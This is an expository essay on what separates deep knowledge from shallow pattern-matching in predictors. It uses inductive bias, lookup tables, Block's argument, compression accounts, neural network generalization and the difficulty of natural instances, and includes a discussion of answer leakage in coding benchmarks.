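# When a predictor has deep knowledge, and what inductive bias has to do with it

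## The question, and what a predictor and an inductive bias are

A system has deep knowledge when it predicts well because it grasps how its subject matter works. People usually contrast this with shallow pattern-matching, which is predicting well from stored answers or from surface cues that happen to go with the right answer. The distinction matters in the study of human and animal learning, and it comes up constantly in arguments about artificial intelligence, where a system may pass every test people set it and still leave them unsure how it did so. It is often easy to tell which of two particular systems has deep knowledge, but much harder to say what the difference consists in, and there are several rival proposals.

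Suppose an engineer wants a calculator that adds any two whole numbers from 0 to 100. She could type in all 10,201 sums and have the machine look up whichever pair the user enters. Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition* (2007) describes a world in which every calculator works like this, and a user who asks for two hundred plus two hundred gets an error message. Alternatively, she could build in the method children learn at school, which is to add the units, carry a one if they come to more than nine, and repeat for the next column. Both calculators are right about every sum of two numbers from 0 to 100. What does the calculator that carries digits have that the one with stored sums lacks?

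A machine that uses the carrying rule keeps working above 100, but this can't be the only difference between it and a lookup table, because the engineer can always extend the table. If she enters the sums up to a thousand, the table gets two hundred plus two hundred right, and a user has to try larger numbers to find a failure. If nobody ever needs larger numbers, the table never fails in use, but it still only retrieves what somebody typed in. Yudkowsky focuses on the source of the answers, arguing that such a machine plays back knowledge that people produced elsewhere and can't produce more. That seems right but incomplete, because the carrying rule also came from outside the machine. The idea of a system "producing" its own answers therefore needs much more explanation before it can serve as a definition.

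### Predictors and learners

A predictor is a fixed rule that gives every input an output, or a probability for each possible output. The output doesn't have to be about the future, so both calculators are predictors. Their input is a pair of numbers and their output is the sum. A learner is a procedure that takes a set of examples and returns a predictor. Neither calculator is a learner, because neither changes in response to examples. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. The training procedure that sets those numbers is a learner, and the network with its numbers frozen is a predictor.

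Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the formal version with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to tell from colour and softness whether a papaya will taste good. Each input x is a papaya's colour and softness, and the correct answer f(x) is 1 for a tasty fruit and 0 for any other. The newcomer tastes m papayas. The results are the training data, S = (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ), and from S the learner produces a predictor h. Some kinds of papaya are commoner than others, and a probability distribution D describes how often each kind turns up. The true error of h is the probability that h is wrong about a papaya drawn from D:

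err(h) = P[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

The learner has no access to D or f, so it cannot compute this number. It can compute only the training error, the share of the m tasted papayas that h gets wrong. To estimate the true error, researchers hold back some examples as test data and check h against them after training. A predictor generalizes to the extent that it is right about inputs outside its training data.

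A predictor can have zero training error and still have a high true error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a predictor that returns the recorded answer for any papaya in the training data and 0 for every other papaya. Its training error is always zero. But if half of the island's papayas are tasty, and colour and softness vary so finely that no later fruit exactly matches an earlier one, its true error is 1/2, no better than a coin toss. The calculator with stored sums avoids this problem because its maker entered every sum in the range, leaving no unseen inputs. Testing on held-back examples can therefore reveal that a predictor has memorised a sample, but it won't reveal that a predictor is using a complete table.

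### Inductive bias

Good generalization requires something besides the examples. The course notes *Inductive Inference* show this with three rows of values for (x, y, z): (2, 3, 5), (4, 6, 10) and (5, 2, 7). The task is to predict y from x and z. One hypothesis is that x + y = z. Another is a list of the three rows as separate cases, with y = 1 for any other input. The list looks absurd, but both hypotheses fit all three rows. They differ on new inputs. For x = 0 and z = 0, the sum rule gives y = 0 and the list gives y = 1.

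Usually, an enormous number of hypotheses fit the examples a learner has seen. Suppose there are 32 possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and the learner has seen the answers to five of them (the textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* has an example of this size). The other 27 answers can each go either way, so 2²⁷ predictors, about 134 million, agree with everything the learner has seen. For any unseen input, exactly half of them answer yes. A learner that gave them all equal weight would therefore give even odds on every new input, however many examples it had seen.

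Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one way of extending the examples to unseen inputs over another. The idea goes back to Tom Mitchell's 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Mitchell defined it as any basis "for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition and then broaden it.

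Yudkowsky (2007), in *Inductive Bias*, illustrates it with swans. Somebody sees a swan for the first time, and it is white. White is then a better guess for the next swan than any other colour, but it does not follow logically that the next swan will be white. It does follow if one adds the assumption that all swans are the same colour. A rigid learning program that sees one white swan and predicts white ever after behaves as though it had made that assumption, and the assumption is its inductive bias. Mitchell (1997), in *Machine Learning*, makes this exact. The inductive bias of a learner A is any minimal set of assertions B such that, for all training data S and every input x, the answer that A gives for x follows deductively from B, S and x together:

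(B ∧ S ∧ x) ⊢ A(x, S).

In the swan example, B is the sentence about colour, S is the record of one white swan, and x is the next swan. The assumption is false because Australia has black swans, and a learner with this bias would do badly there.

Many learners commit less firmly than that. Yudkowsky prefers to describe their bias more generally, as a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any data come in. His example is an urn of ten balls, some red and some white, from which somebody draws without putting any back. The first three balls are red. If the learner knew at the outset that the urn held five of each colour, two of the remaining seven are red, and the probability of a fourth red ball is 2/7. Suppose instead the learner believed that somebody had picked a number p at random between 0 and 1 and made each ball red with probability p. Averaging over p, three reds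 in a row have probability 1/4 and four in a row have probability 1/5, so the probability of a fourth red after three is 4/5. Before the first draw, both learners gave every ball an even chance of being red, but the same evidence then moved their estimates in opposite directions. A prior can also prevent learning altogether. If the learner is certain that a monkey threw in the balls one by one, each independently red with probability 1/4, the answer stays at 1/4 whatever comes out of the urn.

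Another common way to build in a bias is to restrict the predictors that a learner may return. On the island, the learner might consider only rules that classify everything inside a rectangle in the plane of colour and softness as tasty. The restriction can be too tight or too loose. In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, Griffiths drew 100 samples of ten noisy points each from a quadratic curve and fitted three kinds of function to every sample. Straight lines missed the shape of the curve. Eighth-degree polynomials were close to the true curve on average, but they fitted the noise and so varied greatly from one sample to the next. Quadratics did best. When Griffiths raised the sample size to 100 points, the eighth-degree polynomials varied barely more than the quadratics, which suggests that a well-chosen bias matters most when examples are scarce.

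Animals have inductive biases too. Rats learn to avoid a food that made them ill. But in experiments by Garcia and Koelling, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David recount, rats did not learn to avoid a food that came before an electric shock, even after repeated trials, and they did not connect a sound with nausea. B. F. Skinner, by contrast, gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and each pigeon kept repeating whatever it had been doing when the food first arrived. The rats' bias is useful because food can cause sickness and noises do not. It would be a handicap in a world where noises did cause sickness, and no choice of bias removes this kind of risk. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, as Ben David (2024) states it in lecture slides, for every learning algorithm there is some perfectly predictable labelling rule on which its expected error is as bad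 as a coin toss.

Statistical bias, unlike inductive bias, depends on what the truth is, because it is a systematic direction in a learner's errors. A learner that always returns straight lines has a large statistical bias if the truth is a curve and a small one if the truth is a line. Griffiths points out that its inductive bias is the same in both cases.

### What deep knowledge is not

A predictor can store many facts without having deep knowledge. The calculator with stored sums contains 10,201 facts about addition, while the calculator that carries digits needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. The "deep" in deep learning has a different meaning, and refers to the number of layers of computation in a neural network. The number of layers doesn't determine whether a predictor has deep knowledge, because a network with many layers can memorise its training data and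 a program of a few lines can add correctly.

Deep knowledge also differs from knowledge in the philosopher's sense. On the traditional definition, a person knows a statement if it is true, she believes it, and she has a justification for believing it. This definition applies to statements one at a time. Somebody who believes that light is waves because a physicist said so has a justified true belief, but may be unable to work out anything further about light. The carrying calculator can work out any sum, but it is doubtful that it believes anything. Whether language models (systems trained to predict text) know things in a philosophical sense is a separate dispute. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares justified true belief with four rival definitions and reports that 54% of the philosophers surveyed, against 31% of the computer scientists, denied that present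 models know things.

Whether a predictor is conscious is a separate question. A pocket calculator can add by carrying digits even though it presumably has no experiences.

### Five test cases and four accounts

An account of deep knowledge should give plausible results in cases where a predictor seems to have either good performance or a grasp of structure, but not both. Five such cases are especially useful for checking this.

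- An answer table stores a separate answer for every input and computes nothing. The calculator with stored sums is a small one, and for most subjects a complete table would be impossibly large.
- Two predictors forecast the position of a planet. One fits an ellipse to the past positions and reads the next one off the curve; the other works out the force on the planet and derives the motion from it. For a single planet circling a star they give almost the same forecasts. (Researchers have since run experiments on neural networks trained on orbits.)
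- A classifier relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer on the usual inputs but has no part in what makes the answer right. Suppose that one farm on the island happens to grow the best papayas, and the classifier goes by the farm's sticker.
- A system has expertise built in by its designers. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, diagnosed infections with rules that its makers had obtained from doctors. Karp and Wilkins (1989), in *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems*, report that people often dismissed MYCIN and its contemporaries as shallow because they worked from such rules. The carrying calculator belongs here as well.
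- A solver searches exhaustively and learns nothing. Given the rules of noughts and crosses, it plays out every possible continuation to the end before each move, and so it never loses.

On the accuracy account, the simplest of the four, a predictor has deep knowledge of a domain if it is right about enough of the inputs there. The compression account also requires the predictor to have a description much shorter than a list of its right answers. On the inductive-bias account, a predictor has deep knowledge if a good inductive bias makes it do well on natural instances, the inputs that arise in the world. On the mechanism account, a predictor has deep knowledge if the steps by which it computes its answers match the structure that makes those answers right.

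## Accuracy and compression: why an answer table does not count

On the simplest account, deep knowledge is just accuracy. The engineer's two calculators are right about the same sums, so they know addition equally well. In favor of this account, nobody can observe a grasp of structure directly, and teachers and examiners judge by answers. A defender can also say that stored answers look shallow because most tables people meet are incomplete. Perhaps no shallow predictor could be right about all of a wide enough domain.

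### A machine that stores every conversation

The best-known argument against this idea concerns conversation. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block first makes this test harder to pass, because a machine might pass once by luck and because judges are gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines, which posed as a psychiatrist by picking up key words such as "father", fooled people in short conversations. So Block drops the judge and considers the view that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks nobody happens to make. This is the accuracy account applied to conversation. The input is everything said so far, a correct output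 is a sensible reply, and the predictor must be right every time.

Block thinks that the usual objections to defining mental states by behaviour don't apply to this definition of intelligence. People can hide pain and actors can fake it, so behaviour doesn't settle whether somebody is in pain. But faking intelligence perfectly seems to require intelligence. Block argues that it doesn't, by describing a machine that fakes intelligence perfectly without having any.

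1. In an hour, people can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences.
2. Some of these strings are conversations in which one party's every contribution is sensible. There are finitely many of them, so a large and clever team could in principle list them all. To make the replies convincing, the team might give the ones that a particular person would give, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
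3. A very simple machine can converse from the list. The user types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B. When the user replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types out the fourth sentence of one of them.
4. The machine therefore has the capacity to reply sensibly, for an hour, to anything at all.
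5. The machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The argument works equally well with "deep knowledge" in place of "intelligence", and most of the dispute is about step 5. Block defends that step by arguing that all the cleverness belongs to the programmers. If the machine makes a good pun, one of them thought of that exact pun for that exact conversation. He compares the machine with Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

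Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own, even though people built the methods in. This answers the objection that every machine owes its abilities to its makers. It also helps with a difficulty that *Artificial Addition* left open, since the calculator's carrying rule comes from outside it too. An engineer can install that rule without ever having worked out 4,817 plus 2,966, but if she fills in a table instead, somebody has to work out that sum and every other one.

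The origin of the answers can't be the whole explanation, though. Block notes that the strings could conceivably come into existence without programmers. The machine would then not be repeating anyone's answers, yet it would work exactly as before and seem no more intelligent. Looking up the answers disqualifies the machine, whoever or whatever wrote them. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) rules out tables made by sentient beings who act out a response to every possible input, and so excludes Block's programmers.

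*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the last step instead. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence, so we don't need to appeal to its inner processes. If so, the accuracy account would survive. But the list contains whatever replies a clever team judged sensible. The argument therefore needs a fault in the machine's conversation that the team couldn't have removed by editing the list, and it's hard to see what that could be.

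### When the answers leak

Nobody will ever build Block's machine, but partial answer tables are a practical problem for anyone who judges language models by their accuracy. Test data can reveal memorisation only if the model has not trained on them, and developers train models on large amounts of public text that may include the test.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model receives a description of a fault and the code from before a human programmer fixed it. The model changes the code, and it solves the problem if the new version passes tests that the model hasn't seen. Developers widely used the score to measure progress. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave two reasons to stop using it.

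One reason was leakage. For every problem, OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns to try to extract details of the task from GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. In one case, Gemini produced the corrected line of code from the task's identifier alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that a parameter of this name was added in about version 4.1 of the software.

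The other reason was that many of the tests were bad. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, such as the name of a function, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned. Such flaws make scores too low because correct solutions fail. They also favor models that have seen the original fix, since those models may have memorized the arbitrary name that the tests require.

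It doesn't follow that these models are answer tables. OpenAI didn't say what share of the 500 problems had leaked, and it compared the models to students who have seen an exam in advance, who may not remember the answers but will still do better than students who haven't. A higher score can come from more skill or from more exposure, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that set are broken.

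A defender of the accuracy account can deal with leaks by writing new problems. A model that had merely stored the old fixes would do badly on them, so its accuracy over the whole domain was never as high as its score. This doesn't work against Block's machine, because no conversation of an hour or less would be new to it.

### The reply from size

Block's machine would be absurdly large. He considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, with about a hundred of them in an hour's conversation. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block doesn't think this matters, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be conceivable.

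Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that the machine is conceivable and asks what a good conversation shows about machines that could actually exist. He first argues that a judge can infer from a modest random sample of conversations that a machine would cope with a large share of those she never tried. If a machine can handle less than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it replies sensibly in more than three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand.

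A machine that works from memory must have stored all of that share, and the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2ⁿ conversations of n characters. Shieber estimates how much the universe could store by allowing one bit for every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale below which storing information would create a black hole. This gives at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. A memory of that size runs out after log₂ 10²⁰⁰ characters, or about 670, which is some 140 words and less than a minute of talk. A supplement to *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) puts the limit at 37 seconds, or 27 if the calculation includes the time signals take to cross the memory.

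The result depends little on how much information the universe can hold. Even if it could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise only to about 4,000 characters, which is less than five minutes of conversation. Any machine that talks sensibly for longer than that, on whatever subject the judge chooses, must use a method that needs less storage than a table of replies.

Shieber therefore adds a condition to the definition, so that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had anticipated a condition of this kind. He objected that it concerns what goes on inside the system, so anyone who adopts it has conceded his main point, and that it is ad hoc, because its only purpose is to exclude his example. Shieber accepts that the condition is internal but denies that it is ad hoc, since reliance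 on memorised replies is exactly what makes the machine seem unintelligent, and a limit on storage rules that out. He seems to be right. Accuracy can then be excellent evidence of deep knowledge in domains too large for a table, even though deep knowledge does not consist in accuracy.

Block also imagines a computer that uses no table. It stores the position and velocity of every particle in a person's body and works out how the person would respond by solving the equations of motion. Its memory needn't grow as the conversation gets longer, and Block thinks it still wouldn't be intelligent. This is much less obvious than his verdict on the answer table, because the computer reproduces every process that leads the person to an answer, and it's unclear what it leaves out. Block later told Shieber that he had gone too far in a related claim about a robot that works from a description of somebody's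 psychology.

Addition shows how quickly tables grow. There are 10²⁰ numbers of up to 20 digits (counting zero), so an answer table for adding two of them has 10⁴⁰ entries. Each sum takes 68 bits to store. At a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, which Shieber uses as a more realistic density, the table would fill more than 600 planets the size of the Earth. The carrying rule needs two entries for each pair of digits, one with a carry from the previous column and one without. This makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries, plus instructions for moving from column to column. For numbers of up to 60 digits, the table would need 10¹²⁰ entries and the rule would still need 200.

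The carrying rule also contains a table, but a very small one. This suggests that the two calculators differ only in degree.

### Depth as compression

The compression account turns this thought into a definition. A predictor has deep knowledge of a domain to the degree that it predicts well there with a short description. The definition has to trade two things off against each other, because a longer description can usually buy some extra accuracy. The principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, does this by measuring both in bits. It tells a learner with data D to choose the hypothesis H that minimises

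L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to write down whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained.

Suppose a learner has 1,000 worked sums of 20-digit numbers and wants to record the answers in as few bits as possible. A plain list takes 68,000 bits. The carrying rule has 200 entries of 5 bits each, which take 1,000 bits, and the instructions for using it might take another 1,000. If ten of the answers contain misprints, the learner must also list ten exceptions, each taking 10 bits to identify the sum and 68 to record its misprinted answer. The total is 2,780 bits, far fewer than the list takes. With only twenty sums, the list would take 1,360 bits and the rule and instructions about 2,000, so the learner would do better to keep the list. The principle therefore favours a rule only when there are enough data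 for the rule and its exceptions to take fewer bits than a list.

When a predictor gives probabilities, as most do, the second term measures its accuracy. An outcome to which the predictor gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. A correct answer takes no bits if the predictor was certain of it, one bit if the predictor gave it even odds, and many if the predictor thought it very unlikely. Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction* that the bits for a sequence add up to −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence. Compressing data well therefore means predicting them well, once the predictor's own length is added to the total.

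Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* defines a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing it bit by bit, whether or not anybody ever finds that description. Dennett illustrates this with pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each is the same bar code of alternating black and white blocks, with random noise altering between 1% and half of the dots. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If few enough dots have changed, it is shorter to describe the bar code and then list the altered dots. That list takes about 70 bits if nine dots have changed and about 725 bits if a quarter have, which is still a saving. If half have changed, there is no saving. We can add Dennett's definition to the compression account, so that a predictor has deep knowledge of a domain only if the domain contains a real pattern and the predictor exploits it.

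Ray Solomonoff had already gone further in 1964, with a prior that covers every pattern a computer could produce. Imagine feeding a computer a program written by tossing a coin. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs are much more likely than long ones. The probability of a sequence x is the total probability of all the programs whose output begins with x:

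M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over those programs p,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. (Strictly, the sum leaves out programs that merely extend another program already in it.) To predict whether a 1 comes next, one divides M(x followed by 1) by M(x). The prediction leans towards whichever continuation has shorter programs.

Solomonoff's prior amounts to a weighted average over a class that includes every computable predictor. If a predictor in that class has a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, Solomonoff's method never loses more than 100 bits to it in total, on any sequence of any length. But no computer can carry out the method, so the prior can serve only as an ideal. Sterkenburg traces the reason to an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence in which each bit is one that the predictor gave a probability of at most one half.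 The predictor never learns to predict that sequence, which is consistent with the No Free Lunch theorem.

The preference for short programs may not even be what makes the ideal work. Sterkenburg points out that the guarantee follows from giving some weight to every predictor in the class, and that one can write the same prior without mentioning program length. This weakens the claim that short descriptions predict well because the world is simple, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that memorising a huge domain takes a lot of space.

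### Short in which language?

The length of a hypothesis depends on the language it is written in. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are about equally long, but they make different predictions for emeralds first examined after the date. Grue seems more complicated to an English speaker, who has to define it using green, blue and a date. But a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date and green otherwise) would define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so green would seem more complicated to her.

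The usual reply appeals to the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it first receives a translation program. Hence, for two such computers U and V, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of a hypothesis h differ by at most a constant:

|L_U(h) − L_V(h)| ≤ c,

where c depends on U and V but not on h. As the data pile up, a fixed number of bits matters less and less.

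But the constant can be arbitrarily large. In *The Relativity of Induction*, Muhlstein (2020) proves that for any finite set of hypotheses that fit a finite body of data, one can choose a language that ranks them by length in any order. Sterkenburg explains how this fits with the theorem. The difference per symbol between two fixed languages shrinks to nothing as the sequence gets longer, but if the sequence is fixed first, one can choose languages that make the difference anything one likes. Somebody could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the whole table of 10⁴⁰ sums, which would make the table very short in that language.

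The best reply is to fix the language before looking at the predictors, and to choose one that people already use for other things. A program that translates between two ordinary programming languages might take millions of bits, or at most billions. The table of sums takes nearly 10⁴² bits, so no choice between ordinary languages could make it shorter than the carrying rule. The reply is weaker when two hypotheses are close in length. Predicting a single planet with an ellipse takes seven numbers: the orbit's size, its shape, three angles for its orientation, its period and the planet's position at some moment. Predicting it from the force also takes seven: three for the starting position, three for the starting velocity and one for the mass of the star. Which description is shorter depends on how briefly the language can state the law of gravity and the rules for motion along an ellipse.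 With many planets, the description based on the force is shorter, because the mass of the star is the same for all of them and each planet then needs only six numbers.

In such close cases, the choice of language works as an inductive bias. Sterkenburg makes this precise by showing that choosing a universal machine for Solomonoff's prior is equivalent to choosing the predictors' starting weights. The compression account therefore still needs a prior, which is now built into the choice of language.

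### Large networks

Neural networks raise a different problem, because they have very long descriptions and still generalize. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on a standard set of 50,000 images in ten categories, such as aeroplanes and frogs. The networks had more adjustable numbers than there were training images, yet when trained on the correct labels, they did well on new images. Zhang and colleagues then trained the same kinds of network in the same way on random labels. The networks learned these labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new images.

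Random labels have no pattern, so a network that reproduces all of them must in effect contain a list. For 50,000 labels with ten possible classes, that list needs at least 50,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or about 166,000 bits. The networks evidently had room for an answer table of their training data, and the puzzle was why they didn't build one when the labels were correct. At the time, many researchers explained generalization by limits on what a learner could fit, but these networks had no useful limit of that kind.

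Andrew Gordon Wilson's 2025 paper *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* argues that an old kind of result already covers the case. Suppose that, before seeing the data, somebody assigns a prior probability P(h) to every predictor h in a countable set. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent training examples, every predictor in the set satisfies

err(h) ≤ training error(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

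If P(h) is 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is the length of a description of h, then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times L(h). The formula therefore depends on how briefly one can describe the particular predictor that training produced, not on the size of the set or the number of adjustable numbers in the network. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, if a network fits its training data perfectly and has a description of 1,000 bits, the formula guarantees a true error of at most about 8%. For a network that has stored 166,000 bits of random labels, the bound is above 100%, so it rightly gives no guarantee.

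A large network can therefore have deep knowledge on the compression account if it has a short description, even if it takes up a lot of space as stored. Wilson argues that training often produces such networks. He attributes this to a soft inductive bias, meaning that the learner can return almost any predictor but favours simple ones. He shows the same behaviour in a polynomial of very high degree, fitted with a penalty that grows for the higher powers. It fits smooth data with a smooth curve but can still fit pure noise when the data contain nothing else. On this view, the behaviour Zhang and colleagues found is not peculiar to neural networks. How briefly a given network can be described is a further question, and partly an empirical one. In general, no procedure finds the shortest description of an object, so researchers can show that a network is compressible by compressing it, but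 a failure to compress it proves little.

If a trained network can count as short because a short description of it exists, the answer table for addition should count as short too, which is a problem for the account. The table's description is just "for every pair of numbers, store their sum." Shieber avoided this problem by counting the storage that a machine actually uses, but large networks are long by that measure.

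One solution is to measure the learner instead of the finished predictor. In this method, two people have the same pictures, but only one knows the labels, and she sends them to the other one at a time. Before each label, both run the same training program on the labels sent so far. If the resulting network gives the correct next label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. The total number of bits is the length of the training program plus the bits used to send the labels. With ten equally common categories, a learner that only stores what it has seen needs the full 3.3 bits for every new picture, while one that picks up a pattern needs fewer as it goes on. This method doesn't penalize large networks for their size, because the network itself is never sent, but it can't score ready-made predictors such as the two calculators, because they don't learn.

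### Short programs that take too long

A description can also be short because it leaves all the computation until the calculator is used. A third calculator adds b to a by adding one b times. It needs only 20 entries, one for each digit with and without a carry, so its description is shorter than that of the carrying rule. But adding 20-digit numbers this way could take about 10²⁰ steps, which is more than 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. If description length were the only standard, this calculator would have the deepest knowledge of the three.

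In the 1970s, Leonid Levin proposed taking time into account as well, by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Every doubling of the time then adds one bit. This penalty is too small to help here. The counting calculator's 3,000 years add log₂ 10²⁰, or about 66 bits, but having 180 fewer entries makes it about 900 bits shorter. A stricter rule, which counts only the answers a predictor gives before a deadline, works better. The deadline should depend on how people use the answers. With a limit of one second, the counting calculator is right only about sums in which b is less than about a billion, and the carrying calculator does far better.

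The counting calculator may not be shallow. Repeatedly adding one is close to what addition means, so someone could reasonably say that the machine understands addition but is too slow to answer by the deadline. The deadline at least keeps the definition tied to predicting well, which the machine doesn't do.

A deadline doesn't rule out shortcuts. The papaya classifier that goes by the farm's sticker is very short and fast. If nearly all the tasty fruit at the market comes from that farm and nearly all the other fruit doesn't, it is also accurate, and a longer rule about colour and softness may not leave fewer errors to write down. The compression account would then rank the sticker above the properties that make a papaya taste good. The sticker rule does badly on fruit from new farms and fruit whose stickers have been swapped, so a collection with enough of these would leave it many errors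 to write down. But this means that a predictor's depth depends on which papayas go into the collection, and the idea of a short description doesn't settle which ones should.

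## Natural instances: on which cases must a predictor do well?

Whether the sticker rule is a good predictor depends on which cases it is tested on, and there are three standards for choosing them. The worst-case standard is the strictest and requires a predictor to be right about every possible input. The average-case standard requires a small average error on inputs drawn from a probability distribution D, which can be any distribution that someone can state exactly, such as all pairs of 20-digit numbers with equal probability. The natural standard also requires a small average error, but on inputs as they arise in the world. Nobody can write this distribution down, and people can only sample from it, for instance by buying papayas or collecting the sums that shopkeepers do.

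The worst-case standard suits addition, where the carrying rule meets it, but it is too strict for most subjects. A good doctor understands medicine even though she misdiagnoses some patients.

### Problems that are hard only on paper

The choice of standard makes a large difference for satisfiability problems. Each problem is a formula whose variables can be true or false, and the task is to find values that make the formula true or establish that none exist. For example, (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c) is true when a and c are true and b is false. To check a chip design, engineers introduce a variable for each signal and write a formula that is true exactly when the chip gives a wrong output. If no values satisfy the formula, the design is correct.

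Trying every combination is hopeless, because 300 variables already have about 10⁹⁰. Call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a fast method for all satisfiability problems would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Yet modern solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with more than a million variables. A solver picks a value for one variable, derives what follows, and repeats this until it reaches a contradiction. It then traces which choices were responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination. In industrial formulas, a few choices often determine the values of thousands of other variables, and one new clause can rule out a vast number of combinations.

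The same solvers can fail on much smaller formulas, such as random ones with several hundred variables and an unfavourable ratio of clauses to variables. They can also fail on a formula which states that n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes with no two sharing a hole, once n is somewhat larger than ten. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the style of reasoning these solvers rely on needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n to refute such formulas. The solvers are therefore bad at satisfiability by a worst-case standard, even though the engineers who use them have good reason to think them excellent.

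Natural instances can also be harder than random ones. The simplest version of quicksort sorts a list by taking the first item, dividing the rest into smaller and larger items, and doing the same to each part. A random list of 1,000 items takes about 11,000 comparisons on average. A list that is already in order takes 499,500, because the first item is always the smallest and each round removes only that item. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, point out that the lists people need to sort are very often sorted or nearly sorted already, so a programmer who relied on the average over random lists would badly underestimate the number of comparisons.

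### Does "natural" mean "simple to describe"?

A sorted list has a short description and a random list doesn't, which suggests that natural instances might just be the simple ones. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) defends an assumption of this kind for optimisation, where the task is to find the input that gives a function its highest value. The universal distribution makes the idea exact. It is a close relative of Solomonoff's prior and gives each input x the probability

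m(x) = 2^(−K(x)),

where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x.

Li and Vitanyi proved that if an algorithm always finishes, its average case under this distribution is as bad as its worst case, up to a constant factor. More precisely, let T(n) be the longest time that such an algorithm takes on any input of length n. Its average time on inputs of length n, weighted by m, is at least T(n)/c, for some constant c that doesn't depend on n.

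1. For each length n, let xₙ be the first input on which A takes the longest time.
2. A short program can find xₙ by running A on every input of length n and returning the slowest. This may take an absurdly long time, but K(x) counts only the length of the program.
3. Since xₙ has a short description, m gives it a high probability. Of all the probability that m gives to inputs of length n, at least a share 1/c belongs to xₙ.
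4. Even if A took no time at all on the other inputs, its average would still be at least T(n)/c.

Quicksort's average time under m therefore grows as n², as in its worst case. Satisfiability is also hard on average under m, unless some fast method solves every case.

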